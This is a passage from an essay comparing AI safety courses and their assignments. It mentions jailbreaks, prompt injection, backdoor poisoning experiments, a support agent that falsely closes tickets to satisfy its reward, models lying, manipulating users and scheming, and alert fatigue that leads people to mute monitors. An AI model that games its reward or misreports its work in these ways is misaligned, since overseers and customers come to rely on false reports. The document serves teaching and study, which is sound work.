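*ML Safety Scholars*, a summer programme, tried out the course in 2022. According to the *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective*, the organizers surveyed students about why they joined, how good the teaching assistants' support was, what they thought about existential risk from AI, and how many hours they spent. The programme made some students less keen to research AI safety, which the organizers didn't consider necessarily bad, since many had joined to find out whether the work suited them. The survey is useful for running a programme, but it doesn't show whether a student could use STAMP on a monitoring problem.

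### Hendrycks's textbook

Hendrycks's textbook opens with four types of catastrophic risk, and its preface matches each type to a later chapter.

| Type of risk | Kind of cause | Chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Intentional | Governance |
| AI race | Environmental or structural | Collective Action Problems |
| Organizational risks | Accidental | Safety Engineering |
| Rogue AIs | Internal | Single-Agent Safety |

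The preface calls this mapping imperfect because many of the risks and frameworks apply to more than one scenario. A reader who takes it too literally might conclude that machine-learning researchers deal with rogue AIs and safety engineers with careless companies. No single chapter would then cover the support desk, because the reward and the muted alerts belong to different types of risk.

Hendrycks tries to prevent this at the end of the first chapter by describing chains of events that cross the four types of risk. In one, a race between companies leads a developer to spend less on information security, somebody leaks a model, and a malicious person uses it. In another, a race and poor safety practices lead researchers to mistake general progress in AI for progress in safety. They then develop more capable models sooner, which leaves less time to learn how to control them. The second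 chain is more useful for joining the two views because confusion inside the organization changes the kind of model it ends up with.

The safety engineering chapter returns to the first chain. Hendrycks warns there that studying the risks separately can help newcomers, but that the example scenarios are simplified and the risks exist together. A modular course makes a similar assumption, that students can learn the parts first and connect them later. The index gives a rough idea of how often the book makes these connections.

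| Term | Chapters with an index entry |
|---|---|
| Proxy gaming | Overview, Single-Agent Safety, Safety Engineering, Complex Systems |
| Emergent capabilities | Single-Agent Safety, Complex Systems |
| Safety culture | Overview, Safety Engineering, Governance |
| Disaster risk equation | Safety Engineering |
| Bow tie model | Safety Engineering |
| STAMP | Safety Engineering |

Proxy gaming, Hendrycks's name for specification gaming, appears in the most chapters. In the safety engineering chapter, he applies the risk equation to it. People can reduce their exposure by watching for early signs of gaming. They can reduce the hazard by making AIs pursue an idealized goal and by limiting the AIs' power. They can reduce their vulnerability by choosing more accurate proxies, making AIs more robust, or depending on them less.

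This example makes the bridge from Intro to ML Safety much easier to follow, but it doesn't remove the difficulty the engineer found. More accurate proxies seem to make gaming less likely, which would put them under probability, but Hendrycks lists them under vulnerability. Also, most of the remedies change or monitor the model. Depending less on AIs is the remedy that most clearly requires a decision about the whole organization.

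The complex systems chapter also uses ideas from single-agent safety. Hendrycks describes a politician who pursues employment as a way to improve residents' lives. She may become so attached to the employment figures that she approves a factory likely to leak toxic waste. An AI agent that breaks a long-term goal into smaller ones might similarly pursue one of them at the expense of the original. Comparisons like this help students recognise the same pattern in both cases, but students can't learn from them how the organization around an agent should change in response to its behaviour.

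In another passage in that chapter, Hendrycks argues that keeping people in the loop can't guarantee safety, because people make mistakes and AI systems will probably act too fast for anyone to approve each decision. A company that planned to rely on human approval would then need something else, perhaps other AI systems as overseers, which would bring their own risks. A student who used a fact about the agent, such as its speed, to change a conclusion about the organization in this way would pass the inference test.

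The tools of safety engineering seem to reappear less often. The index has entries for STAMP, the bow tie model and the risk equation only in the chapter that introduces them. The index is incomplete, though, since it omits the complex systems chapter's reference back to black swans, meaning extreme events that nobody foresaw. A chapter can also use an idea without naming it. The governance chapter suggests that AI companies set up an internal audit team, independent of senior management, that reports directly to the board. In STAMP's terms, the team would give the board better information about the process it controls. The same chapter describes standards under which evaluators would test a model for dangerous capabilities or tendencies before anyone trained it further or released it, so what a company may do would depend on an agent-level measurement. Students could learn a lot from analysing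 both proposals with STAMP, but an instructor would probably have to set the exercise.

The preface also calls the book "somewhat modular" and invites readers to choose their chapters. An instructor who assigns only the chapters on single-agent safety and governance gives students both views but omits a connection between them, because the pages that apply the risk equation to proxy gaming are in another chapter.

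Courses based on the book have divided it in different ways. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024) announced a free online course with nine weeks of facilitated small-group discussions, followed by a four-week personal project. Participants could connect the system-level and agent-level views in the discussions or the project, but the suggested project, a brief research exercise on a relevant topic, could also cover only one. Hendrycks now also offers an abridged and updated version on Coursera, with one module on what AI can do and what drives its progress, one on the major risks, and one on governance. Neither single-agent safety nor safety engineering has its own module.

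### Courses at Oxford and Queens College

The University of Oxford's *AI Safety and Alignment* (2025) taught separate modules over one week. Monday covered the alignment problem, Tuesday alignment methods and evaluation, Wednesday monitoring and interpretability (the study of how models work inside), and Thursday the sociotechnical aspects of alignment. Friday was for guest speakers. Each of the four topics had a three-hour lecture and a three-hour lab. On Monday afternoon, students studied specification gaming and goal misgeneralization in small simulated worlds, and on Thursday they did a policy exercise.

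Thursday's lecture covered governance, the economic effects of AI, and security. The syllabus doesn't mention accident analysis, so students apparently learned the system-level view mostly as public policy. To pass, students on one doctoral programme had to take part in the labs and write 1,500 words on an alignment failure of their choice. One day in four on the system-level view may be reasonable for doctoral students in machine learning, but they show what they can do with it in the report, and a student could write a good report on specification gaming without mentioning any organization. A small change to the assignment would fix this, such as asking how a particular company would notice the failure and who there could stop it.

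*Philosophy and the Challenge of the Future*, a 15-week philosophy course at Queens College in New York, took a broader approach and was open to students with no knowledge of AI. It combined philosophy and AI safety with science, technology and society, a field that studies how technology and social institutions shape each other. Its instructor, who had trained in all three fields, describes the course in *I designed an AI safety course (for a philosophy department)* (2023).

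The syllabus has six blocks, but some of its weeks mix the system-level and agent-level views. In week 5, on the risks of AI, students read part of *Human Compatible*, a book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and a paper on AI and normal accidents. Normal accident theory holds that accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts are tightly coupled, so that trouble in one part quickly spreads to others. In week 12, students read Russell on the misuse of AI, along with a chapter on risk and responsibility by Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology.

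Students read about normal accidents in week 5 but don't study how AI systems might learn values and pursue goals until week 8, so most would have found it difficult to say what the accident paper left out about the agent. The last two weeks cover technical alignment and governance separately. Still, an instructor trained in all three fields can point out connections in any class, and these wouldn't appear in the syllabus. Oxford's students heard from more specialists, but perhaps from fewer people who could have taught both the Monday and Thursday classes.

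### The case for modules

Teaching in separate blocks gives students time to learn each topic properly. Intro to ML Safety has five lectures on monitoring, with programming assignments on detecting anomalies and Trojans (hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model by tampering with its training data). A course that discussed the company in every class would have to leave some of this out.

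Modules also make it easier to find teachers. Oxford could invite Neel Nanda from Google DeepMind and Robert Trager from the university's AI governance initiative without expecting either to teach the other's subject. Prerequisites are clearer too. Oxford could ask for Python and probability because most of its classes used them, and a reader who already understands neural networks can skip the chapter on them in Hendrycks's book.

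Separate modules are also easier to update, which matters in a field that changes quickly. When Intro to ML Safety came out, its lecture on making AI systems averse to power wasn't ready because there was little experimental research to teach. The creators left a gap in the alignment block and released the lectures that were ready. If that lecture had been part of a case running through the whole course, they would have had to wait or rewrite the case.

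These are reasons to expect students to learn each view well, but the course will be coherent only if students then connect the views without help. The medical experiments give some reason to doubt that they will, because even students who had both subjects on one page did better when the text linked them. A modular course may teach the two views several weeks apart.

However, those students were novices who had read for half an hour, and someone who has spent five weeks on each view has more knowledge to draw on. The engineer's bow tie diagram suggests that experienced people can sometimes connect the two views themselves. Doctoral students and professionals might often manage this while first-year undergraduates rarely do, but nobody seems to have tested it with AI safety students.

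Ethics modules inside computer science courses are probably the closest comparison. For example, a philosopher might teach one class on privacy in a database course. To find out whether students connect the module with the rest of the course, an evaluator could look at an ordinary database assignment a month later that doesn't mention ethics, and check whether students who took the module designed databases that collect less personal data than those of students who didn't.

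Even a good result would only partly apply to separate modules. The philosopher's class takes place inside the technical course and can use its examples, so the teaching already connects the two subjects to some extent. Students who spend five weeks on models and then five weeks on organizations get less help making those connections and would probably do worse.

### Joining modules that already exist

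The simplest way to connect separate modules without rebuilding the course is to use the first block's tools again in every later block. In Intro to ML Safety, students could draw one company's control structure during the safety engineering block and revise it in the last 20 minutes of each later block.

The monitoring block shows what they would gain. Suppose the company with the support desk buys a detector that flags 90% of false closures and 5% of sound ones. At first, 300 of every 1,000 closures the agent makes are false. The detector flags 270 of them and 35 sound closures, so nearly 90% of its alerts are correct. The developers then retrain the agent, and false closures fall to 10 in 1,000. The same detector now flags 9 of them and about 50 sound closures, so only about 15% of its alerts are correct.

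Students of machine learning can do this calculation, and students of accidents know that people stop reading alarms that are usually wrong. Students need both kinds of knowledge to predict that the engineer on call may mute the detector because the agent has improved. They might then recommend a stricter alert threshold or assign someone to check a few closures by hand. They would also have applied STAMP to a problem, which the oil and gas engineer never saw happen in the course.

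The other blocks could also use the support desk as a shared case. In the robustness block, customers discover that a certain phrase makes the agent issue a refund, and students work out who would notice the extra refunds and how soon. In the alignment block, the developers reward the agent for high customer ratings, and students decide whether the manager can still use those ratings to judge it. In the systemic safety block, an intruder gains access to the agent's account, and students list what the intruder can now do with it.

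These repairs have drawbacks. Twenty minutes in each of four blocks takes up 80 minutes of teaching, so something else has to go. Guest lecturers won't know the case, so the course leader will have to brief them or run that part of the class. The blocks also become harder to replace, because a new monitoring lecture needs a new question about the support desk.

Students may also apply the solutions from the support desk example to every problem, so the final assignment should use a company they haven't studied. It should also count towards the grade, because if only the separate blocks carry marks, busy students will reasonably treat the connections between them as optional.

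## Weekly seminars joined by debates and projects

A weekly seminar covers a new topic at every meeting, often with a guest speaker, and relies on term-long assignments to connect the topics. In a course made of separate modules, the third lecture on monitoring can build on the second, whereas a seminar may go from employment one week to interpretability the next, and students can follow either class without the other. Seminar students meet the system-level and agent-level views closer together in time than they would in separate modules, but they mostly have to connect them in their own debates, presentations and projects. The course's coherence therefore depends a lot on what those assignments require.

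### Thirteen topics at Harvard

In autumn 2025, the computer scientist Boaz Barak taught a graduate seminar on AI safety at Harvard. While planning it, he asked for advice online in *Call for suggestions*. He hoped to cover many ways AI could go wrong, from malfunction and misuse to arms races. He also wanted to learn from fields such as aviation and drug safety, and to discuss policy. He admitted that these aims conflicted somewhat.

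The syllabus for Harvard's *CS 2881R* (2025) has 13 weekly classes of nearly three hours each. It also lists the experiments that Barak planned for groups of students to run and present.

| Date | Topic | Planned student experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 4 September | Introduction | Train a model on a well-behaved model's outputs, then test it on other data |
| 11 September | How developers train language models | Search for the opening words of a prompt that most improve a model's scores |
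| 18 September | Jailbreaks, prompt injection and security | Attack models and see whether more reasoning helps them resist |
| 25 September | Model specifications | Test whether models follow their specifications in different domains |
| 2 October | Content policies | Evaluate open and closed models |
| 9 October | Recursive self-improvement | Undecided, with one idea about whether coding needs general skills |
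| 16 October | Capabilities versus safety | None |
| 23 October | Scheming, reward hacking and deception | Show how impossible tasks lead a model to lie |
| 30 October | Economic impacts | Undecided |
| 6 November | Interpretability | Undecided |
| 13 November | Emotional reliance and persuasion | Undecided |
| 20 November | Military and surveillance uses | Undecided |
| 4 December | Possible futures of AI | Project presentations instead |

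A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to break its own rules, and a prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material that the model reads. A model specification is a developer's written account of how its model should behave. Recursive self-improvement means using AI systems to build better ones. A scheming model pursues its aims while hiding them from its overseers. Reward hacking is another name for specification gaming.

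*AI Safety Course Intro Blog* lists lessons from aviation and other transport safety among possible questions for the class, but Barak warned there that the class would probably not get to many of the questions. The schedule includes defence in depth and lessons from software security in the class on jailbreaks, but it has no class on accidents. As at Oxford, students seem to have met the system-level view mostly through policy, economics and security.

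About a month into the course, Barak assessed it in *Learnings from AI safety course so far*. He called it a "tasting menu" because many of its topics deserved their own course, and he wasn't sure he wanted to change that. He also worried about balancing technical and philosophical material, fearing that students learn less when lectures get too philosophical and there isn't enough hands-on work.

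Barak didn't want a seminar where each visitor gave a "canned talk" unrelated to the last, so he taught many of the classes himself and wanted every lecture to fit with what students had already seen. A host who attends every class can point out connections that visitors wouldn't know to make, although this takes time. In the class on model specifications, a group exercise ran so long that he moved the experiment to the following week and skipped some material.

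That exercise was promising because it connected an organization's decisions to an agent's behavior. Students wrote their own specifications, and the planned experiment tested whether models follow such documents. A student who found that models often ignore one kind of rule could conclude that the company needs another safeguard for it.

Barak also works part-time at OpenAI, which Harvard disclosed in the syllabus as a potential conflict of interest. He wrote that speakers from OpenAI were easier to recruit, but he had confirmed seven from elsewhere. Most of those seven appear in the syllabus under technical topics, while the guests for content policies and economic impacts both came from OpenAI. The conflict probably matters more for these system-level topics than for a lecture on jailbreaks, because the speaker's employer is part of the system under discussion.

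The seminar is running again in autumn 2026. Barak (2026) lists six lectures up to 8 October, with cyber capabilities now in the second week and economics in the fifth. The economics speakers this time are two academics, Erik Brynjolfsson and Chad Jones. The notes for the economics lecture include experiment code, so a week on society now has an experiment too.

### What Harvard's students practised

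Students applying in 2025 had to reproduce a variant of a result on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general. For the mini-project, students replicated one of five papers with a small change. For the final project, they could extend a replication or do more open-ended research. Groups volunteered to present the weekly experiments, and others wrote blog posts about the classes. *CS 2881r AI Safety Week 1 Introduction*, by Jay, Natalia and Atticus, was the first of these posts. Jay hoped the course would show him threats he had overlooked.

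Harvard's *Student Final Projects* (2025) summarizes 19 projects, which were the students' largest piece of work. All are technical studies of models or methods, and none examines an organization, although students heard about labour markets and military surveillance in class.

Because the main assignment is replication, students get a lot of practice with the agent-level view and hardly any with the system-level view, whatever the lectures covered. A student who reproduces a result has to train or prompt a model, measure its behaviour and compare the numbers with the original. She can do all of this well without asking who would use the model, who would see its mistakes or who could switch it off.

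There are still good reasons to assign replications. The head teaching fellow, who ran much of the project work, pointed out that a paper's main figure is hard to reproduce but easy to check, which makes grading manageable. Students also learn how fragile some published results are.

Two of the projects came close to combining the system-level and agent-level views. One team tested five language models on drafting civil complaints and found that they relied on invented case law at rates from 5% to over 30%. The team warned that this is especially dangerous for people who represent themselves in court, because they lack the legal training to check the output. The project therefore considered both the models' errors and who is able to catch them. The next step would have been to ask how courts should respond.

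Another team studied how much poisoned training data it takes to plant a backdoor, or Trojan, in a model. It trained 175 copies of a small model with 16 proportions of poisoned data, and the backdoor worked half the time when about 3.6% of the data was poisoned. According to Harvard's summary, identical data near that level produced a backdoored model in some training runs but not in others.

Suppose a bank approves a dataset after testing one model trained on it, then trains a new model on the same data every month. If half of all training runs produce a backdoor, February's model has a 50% chance of having one even if January's model tested clean. The bank should therefore test every model instead of approving the data once. In perhaps an afternoon, the team could have written a one-page memo on what a bank should do with the result, extending its finding about models to a conclusion about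 an organization.

The head teaching fellow's recommendations were mostly about how the course was run. The fellow suggested starting the final projects before November, sharing the grading rubrics sooner, enforcing the readings a bit more, and giving the weekly experiments, which were optional and ungraded in 2025, more structure and some credit. Giving credit would also help join the system-level and agent-level views, because staff could then ask students to add something to each experiment, such as two minutes on what an organization should do differently because of it.

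### What the evaluation can and cannot tell

At the end of term, Harvard (2025) invited all 65 students to evaluate the course, and 44 responded. The 35 who rated it overall gave it a mean of 4.43 out of 5, against a department mean of 3.99. They rated the feedback on their work lower, at 3.59, slightly below the department's 3.68.

The written comments are more informative, and they are mixed. One student, who had enrolled with an interest in algorithmic bias, data privacy and environmental impact, wrote that the course helped clarify how technical research relates to social and policy concerns. Another found the assignments "a bit disjoint from what happened in the class". A third wanted more problem sets or technical lectures and found some lectures very speculative, especially those on societal impacts.

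All three may be right. An attentive student can pick up connections from lectures even if no assignment requires them. The assignments might also partly explain the complaint about speculation, because a student who has tested a claim about jailbreaks has better evidence than one who has only heard a claim about employment. But tastes differ too, and another student found the talks on economics and content policy particularly eye-opening.

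The student who called the assignments disjoint had a larger objection, that the course took the AI industry's safety research "as gospel" and left too little time to question it. Such questioning matters for combining the system-level and agent-level views, because a student who never challenges a speaker's account of how a company handles risk has little chance to notice how a fact about the model would affect that account.

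When asked whether the course had changed their views on AI safety, one student replied, "Not really, but I gained the language to talk about it a little better." The student may have already reasoned well and needed only the terms, but could equally have learned two vocabularies without learning how to translate between them.

The mean of 4.43 doesn't show which of these is more common. Harvard's form covered the readings, assignments, instructor, workload and other topics, but had no problem like those in the inference test. Students also enjoyed the course for many reasons, including the famous guests, the manageable workload and, in one case, the snacks and coffee. A student could have ticked "excellent" because they learned to connect the views or because they liked hearing from Anthropic.

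The score also comes from only part of the class. If the 30 students who gave no overall rating would have averaged 3.5, the mean for all 65 would have been 4.00, almost exactly the department's. The department's figure presumably also leaves out students who gave no rating, so the course may really have been more popular than most. But the score isn't evidence for or against the course's coherence, which an instructor could assess only by testing the students.

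### Debating papers at Princeton

In Peter Henderson's spring 2025 seminar at Princeton, *COS 598A*, debates counted for 35% of the grade. From the second week, each class had two panels, each on one or two research papers. One student presented the paper in at most eight minutes. Two proponents then argued for it, as if reviewing it for a conference, and two critics argued against it. The proponents replied, and the rest of the class joined in. Everyone in the audience scored the paper before and after the debate, and the staff shared both results.

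Princeton required someone to criticize every paper, which provides part of what the dissatisfied Harvard student found lacking. It also asked the critics to be precise, by saying which experiment was missing rather than calling the experiments uncompelling.

However, a critic who follows that advice will usually stay within the paper's own field. For example, one paper on the reading list is about language models that learn to manipulate users when developers train them on user feedback. A critic could reasonably ask for tests on more models or with real users, but nothing in the role would lead her to ask who at the company reads the feedback, or whether that person could tell manipulated praise from genuine praise.

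The class on 5 March came closest to combining the two views. In the first half, Barak, the guest speaker, described a method of training models to recall and reason about written safety rules before they answer. In the second half, students debated papers on sociotechnical failures. The suggested readings included a case study of a child maltreatment hotline that uses an algorithm in its screening decisions, and a paper on how performance pressure affects people who make decisions with AI. One discussion question was how this kind of understanding should change the design of algorithms.

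To answer it, students would have to use a fact about an organization to change a decision about a model, which is half of the inference test. But they chose their papers from a list and debated one or two at a time, so they could easily have gone through the afternoon without connecting its two halves. An instructor could fix this by requiring one critic to object to the method in the guest's talk using a fact from the hotline, for example that staff under pressure meet cases no rule covers. The critic would then have to ask who would rewrite the rules and how soon.

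The votes before and after each debate mainly measure whether opinion moved, not what students learned, and an average can hide even that movement. Suppose ten students score a paper 5 and ten score it 6, for an average of 5.5. If the first ten raise their score to 8 after the debate and the others lower theirs to 3, everyone has changed their mind but the average is still 5.5. Individual changes are also hard to interpret unless students write down which argument moved them. Adding that question to the form would take little effort, and the answers would show how often a fact about an organization affected someone's opinion of a technical paper.

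The timing of the project, which carried half the grade, was a bigger obstacle. Princeton required proposals by 7 March, two days after the sociotechnical class, but the two classes on governance weren't until April. The proposal also had to state a hypothesis and outline the data, models and metrics, which suits an experiment on a model better than a study of a company. Harvard had a similar problem, as students started their final projects in early November but didn't reach military uses until the 20th. Students are likely to build their projects on whatever they have heard by the deadline, so an instructor who wants projects to use both views should teach some of each before proposals are due.

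### Project choice at Stanford and required parts at Shibaura

Stanford's CS120 explicitly separates "model-specific and systemic safety issues" (Stanford, 2025). In its latest published schedule, for autumn 2025, most classes are technical, with topics such as reward functions, interpretability and red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). One class covers governance, together with the evaluation of AI systems.

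Students take weekly quizzes on the lectures and readings, and a final project makes up a third of the grade. For the project, they can run experiments, review the literature or write policy recommendations. This choice suits students from different backgrounds, but it also lets them stay with the view they already know. For example, a programmer will probably run an experiment, and a policy student will probably write recommendations.

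Stanford's peer reviews could correct this. Each student writes two, which together count for a twelfth of the grade. If the instructor paired students running experiments with students writing policy papers, the policy student would have to say what the experiment implies for her recommendations, and the programmer would have to say whether a recommendation depends on something nobody can yet measure in a model.

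A course at the Shibaura Institute of Technology in Tokyo gives students less freedom and probably comes closer to combining the system-level and agent-level views. *Beyond Prompting* (Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen, 2026) describes the 2024 course, which fitted a normal 14-week programme into seven mornings of three and a half hours each. The course was for graduate students but also admitted exchange students, and its 35 participants worked in seven fixed groups. The first two weeks of the programme covered machine learning, and the rest were mostly about alignment, with some governance in week six. Students did no programming. Each session combined lectures or an invited talk with an hour of group discussion and short presentations.

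For the final project, each team wrote a short report and gave a presentation, which together counted for half of the grade. The report had to set out a system's risks, the stakeholders and the harms they might suffer, the methods for evaluating those risks, the criteria for success, and the reasons for the proposed mitigation. Because these parts belong to one plan, it is easy to see a mismatch between them, such as when a team identifies harm to patients but tests only the grammar of the model's answers.

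The plan can still leave out the organization. A team could meet every requirement by naming the affected patients, testing the model with hostile prompts, and proposing more training, without asking who runs the hospital's system or who reads its alerts. Requiring teams to also identify the person or office that must act on the evaluation, and what might stop them, would close this gap.

Tan and colleagues surveyed the class at the end and received 19 answers. Sixteen students said they had at least somewhat achieved the goal for ethics and safety reasoning, and two said they had not achieved it at all. Sixteen were satisfied with the course. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is limited because the survey was voluntary, the students rated themselves, and there were no quizzes before and after the course and no blind marking of the reports. One team's project later became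 a workshop paper at a machine-learning conference.

Students at Shibaura also asked for small technical demonstrations and fewer guest lectures. In response, Tan and colleagues considered holding fewer talks and using the time for one in-depth case, in which groups would rehearse a whole evaluation and mitigation plan. That seems a better use of a morning than another talk.

### A safety case as the shared assignment

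A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Two of Princeton's weekly reading lists included papers on safety cases. Writing a safety case could be the shared assignment in a seminar, because the argument has to cover both the model and the people around it. Analysing a real incident can also cover both, but a safety case makes students reason about a system before anything has gone wrong. The version below is a proposal with invented figures, and nobody has tried it in a class.

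A chain of 12 pharmacies wants to use an AI agent for repeat prescriptions. The agent either approves a request or refers it to a pharmacist for a full review. A pharmacist also checks each approved request before handing over the drug. Students receive a file of evidence and have 1,500 words to argue for or against this claim:

*If the agent handles repeat prescriptions in these 12 branches, fewer than 2 in 100,000 requests will end with a patient receiving a dangerous combination of drugs.*

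The pharmacies' records show that 1 request in 200 would produce a dangerous combination if everyone approved it. The model evidence comes from a test in which engineers gave the agent 2,000 such requests. It approved 40 of them, or 2%. The organizational evidence comes from an audit in which inspectors slipped 50 dangerous approvals into the pharmacists' daily work and made sure that none could reach a patient. The pharmacists missed five, or 10%. If the agent's errors and the pharmacists' errors are independent, then

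Risk = 1/200 × 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.00001

which is 1 in 100,000 and within the limit. Neither kind of evidence would be enough alone. With no pharmacist, the risk would be 10 in 100,000. With an agent that approved everything, it would be 50 in 100,000.

A careful student will notice that 50 trials is a small sample. The 95% confidence interval for the pharmacists' miss rate runs from about 3% to 22%, and at 22% the risk is 2.2 in 100,000, just over the limit. She might support the claim on condition that the inspectors run a larger audit.

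After the students hand in this first version, the instructor reveals that the agent attaches a note to every approval saying "no dangerous combinations found". The inspectors did their audit without these notes. In a later trial, pharmacists who saw the note before deciding missed 60% of the dangerous approvals, presumably because they trusted it. The risk is now 6 in 100,000, three times the limit. The agent is no less accurate than before, but its note has made the human check less effective. The student could recommend hiding the note until the pharmacist has recorded her own decision, and then repeating the audit.

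The instructor also reveals that three branches keep some patients' records in an older system that the agent can't read. The engineers tested the agent on complete records, so its 2% error rate may not hold in those branches. This time, a fact about the organization weakens the evidence about the model. A sensible revision would limit the claim to the other nine branches until someone moves the records. As in the inference test, the instructor should also add a fact that doesn't affect the claim, such as the supplier's new address.

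| Criterion | Marks | What earns full marks | What earns few |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | 3 | A definite use, place and limit on harm | "The agent is safe" |
| Model evidence | 4 | Explains what the test measured and where the result may not hold | Quotes the 2% and moves on |
| Organizational evidence | 4 | Explains how well the pharmacists' check works, and in what conditions | Says that a human is in the loop |
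| Link | 5 | Uses both error rates in one argument and asks whether one affects the other | Gives two separate accounts |
| Revision | 4 | Changes the right part of the argument for each new fact | Rewrites everything, or nothing |

A student who writes two excellent but separate accounts gets 11 marks out of 20, so she would fail with a pass mark of 12. That is harsh but defensible, provided the class has practised making links and seen the rubric beforehand.

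Teams could write the first version together. Barak's class included engineers, scientists and law students, and one participant complained that the diverse backgrounds made it harder to find cohesive project groups. A mixed team would have an advantage in this assignment, but the engineer might write about the test and the lawyer about the audit, without either reading the other's half. Each student should therefore do the revision alone, in class, in about half an hour.

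Students who have to argue that a system is safe may also look for favourable evidence and stop when they have enough. A second team, like Princeton's critics, could look for flaws in the safety case and earn marks for finding a condition under which the evidence no longer supports the claim.

For this assignment, somebody has to write a believable file of evidence, and the marker has to understand both confidence intervals and how a pharmacy works, or find a colleague who does. The assignment also covers only one hazard in one small business, so it would not prepare students for every question about a military system or a labour market. In a seminar like Harvard's, it could replace the mini-project, leaving the final project free for research. Students who can program could run the model test themselves on a public model and take only the pharmacists' results from the file.

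## Levels of analysis

In the pharmacy safety case, students need to combine the agent's error rate, which describes a model, with the pharmacists' miss rate, which describes a workplace. A course built on levels of analysis combines levels in this way throughout. The instructor assigns each question to one of several nested levels and has students study how the levels affect one another. Four levels are enough for most cases: the model, the people who use it, the organization that runs it, and the surrounding industry and state. Each level includes the one below it, so a question about users is also about the model they are using.

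The agent-level view then covers the lowest level, and the system-level view covers the other three and the links between all four. The two views can be used together because they address different questions. For example, why the agent closed a ticket it hadn't solved is a question about the model, while why nobody noticed for a month is a question about the company.

### Levels in international relations

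Scholars of war and diplomacy have used levels of analysis for over sixty years. In *Man, the State, and War* (1959), Kenneth Waltz sorted the causes of war into those found in individuals, states and the international system. Singer (1961), in *The Level-of-Analysis Problem in International Relations*, complained that his colleagues drifted between levels without noticing, and compared what scholars could learn at two of the levels.

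A scholar who studies the whole international system can see patterns of alliance, but tends to treat nations as identical and to overrate the system's influence on them. Scholars who study single nations can see how governments reach decisions, but are tempted to exaggerate the differences between countries. Singer compares choosing a level to choosing a map projection, because every projection distorts something and is still useful. AI safety students could make similar mistakes, such as assuming that models are much alike if they study only companies, or that companies are if they study only models.

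Ray (2001), in *Integrating Levels of Analysis in World Politics*, notes that Waltz and Singer meant different things by a level. For Waltz it is where a cause lies, and for Singer it is the thing whose behaviour a scholar wants to explain. This affects how easily a student can combine levels. An explanation of why one agent falsely closed 300 tickets can include causes from every level, including the reward and the executive's target. Findings about different things are harder to combine. Singer gives the example of two statements about conflict between great powers, that the international system tends to split into two camps and that each power presses its weaker neighbours to join it. One may well follow from the other, but scholars have to verify them in different ways, and he argues that they cannot combine the two without first translating between levels.

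The support desk example shows a simple translation between levels. Suppose one team finds that the agent falsely closes 10 tickets a day, and another finds that the company takes 21 days on average to discover a false closure. Then about 10 × 21 = 210 customers are waiting at any time for help with a problem the company believes it has solved. This assumes that the company eventually discovers every false closure, which neither team tested.

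*"Level of Analysis" and "Unit of Analysis"* (2007) makes a related distinction between the unit of analysis, which is what a scholar studies, and the level of analysis, which is how the scholar studies it. A student can keep the support agent as her unit and still explain its behaviour at the level of the company, whose executive chose the target. "Level of analysis" has other uses that may confuse her. Dönmez and Falenska, for example, use it for the scale of a norm, from one person's preferences to universal morality.

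### Levels in accident research

In international relations, a higher level is a larger whole, while in safety engineering it usually also has authority over the level below. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes six levels, from lowest to highest: the hazardous work itself, staff, management, the company, regulators and associations, and government. Laws, policies and plans pass down through these levels, and reports and data pass back up.

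Rasmussen objected that each level had its own academic discipline. Engineers studied the process, psychologists the operators, management scholars the company, and lawyers and political scientists the government. Theories of management in particular paid little attention to the hazard and treated running a hospital like running a bank. He wanted "vertical" studies that follow one kind of hazard through every level. In his own research, combining models from several disciplines had helped to design tools for individual workers but hadn't explained how the whole system performed. People often adapted to local safety improvements in ways nobody had predicted.

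The 1987 ferry disaster at Zeebrugge, Belgium, is one of Rasmussen's examples. The people responsible for the ship's design, the harbours, the cargo, the passengers, the timetable and the crew each tried to be cost-effective in their own work. None of them could easily see that their decisions together had created the conditions for the ferry to capsize.

The AcciMap, a diagram that Rasmussen developed with Inge Svedung, would be easy to use in class. Students would write each decision or event on the level where it happened and draw lines to whatever it affected. In one of Rasmussen's maps, a truck carrying dangerous goods ends up in a ditch and its tank leaks into a drinking-water supply. Lines run from the truck's speed and the narrow road up to the transport schedule, the road maintenance budget and national transport policy.

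Leveson's hierarchy of controllers in STAMP builds on Rasmussen's levels. Each level sets constraints on the one below and needs feedback about whether those constraints hold. Leveson also draws separate hierarchies for developing a system and operating it, and the people in each have to keep those in the other informed. This separation suits AI well, because the company that trains a model is often not the company that uses it. The developer bases its tests on assumptions about how the model will be used, and the company using it is in the best position to report when those assumptions are wrong.

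### Three layers for evaluating AI

In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied similar ideas to AI systems that generate text, images, audio or video. They drew on the safety engineering principle that context determines whether a capability causes harm. They proposed three layers of evaluation and used misinformation as an example.

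| Layer | What evaluators study | A question about misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The AI system and its technical parts, including training data and filters | How often does the system produce false statements? |
| Human interaction | People who use the system or see its output | Do readers believe the statements, and do labels on AI content help? |
| Systemic impact | Society, the economy, institutions and the natural environment | Does the public lose trust in shared media? |

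Evaluators can work on all three layers at once, because the layers aren't sequential steps and Weidinger and colleagues don't rank them by importance. The boundaries between layers are gradual. For instance, testers who attack a model are measuring its capability, but how hard they find it to misuse the model is also part of the human interaction layer. The layers also affect one another. Social factors can change a model's capabilities, since the opinions and backgrounds of the people who label training data influence how the model behaves.

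Weidinger and colleagues collected the safety evaluations of generative AI that they knew of up to October 2023. Most of these evaluations tested capabilities, and few covered human interaction or systemic impact. The balance may have changed since then, but an instructor who fills a reading list with published evaluations should check that the list also covers human interaction and systemic impact.

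Later researchers have kept the three layers and adapted them to new subjects. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on disagreement among people who label data, repeats the point that capability tests give early signs of harm but not sufficient evidence of it. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) extends the framework to AI agents at work. Its capability layer includes the agents' goals and the environment they act in. The paper also considers how agents affect relations between people. For example, managers may judge and direct their staff differently when an AI system generates the targets.

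For a course, the systemic layer is probably too broad. Weidinger and colleagues use it for both care in a clinic and the national labour market. A manager could change how a clinic works within a week, but nobody could change a labour market that quickly. Splitting the layer into one level for the organization and another for the industry and state gives the four levels described above.

### The support desk on four levels

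Students could place the 300 unsolved tickets on these levels, with a few more invented facts to complete the case.

| Level | Question | Answer |
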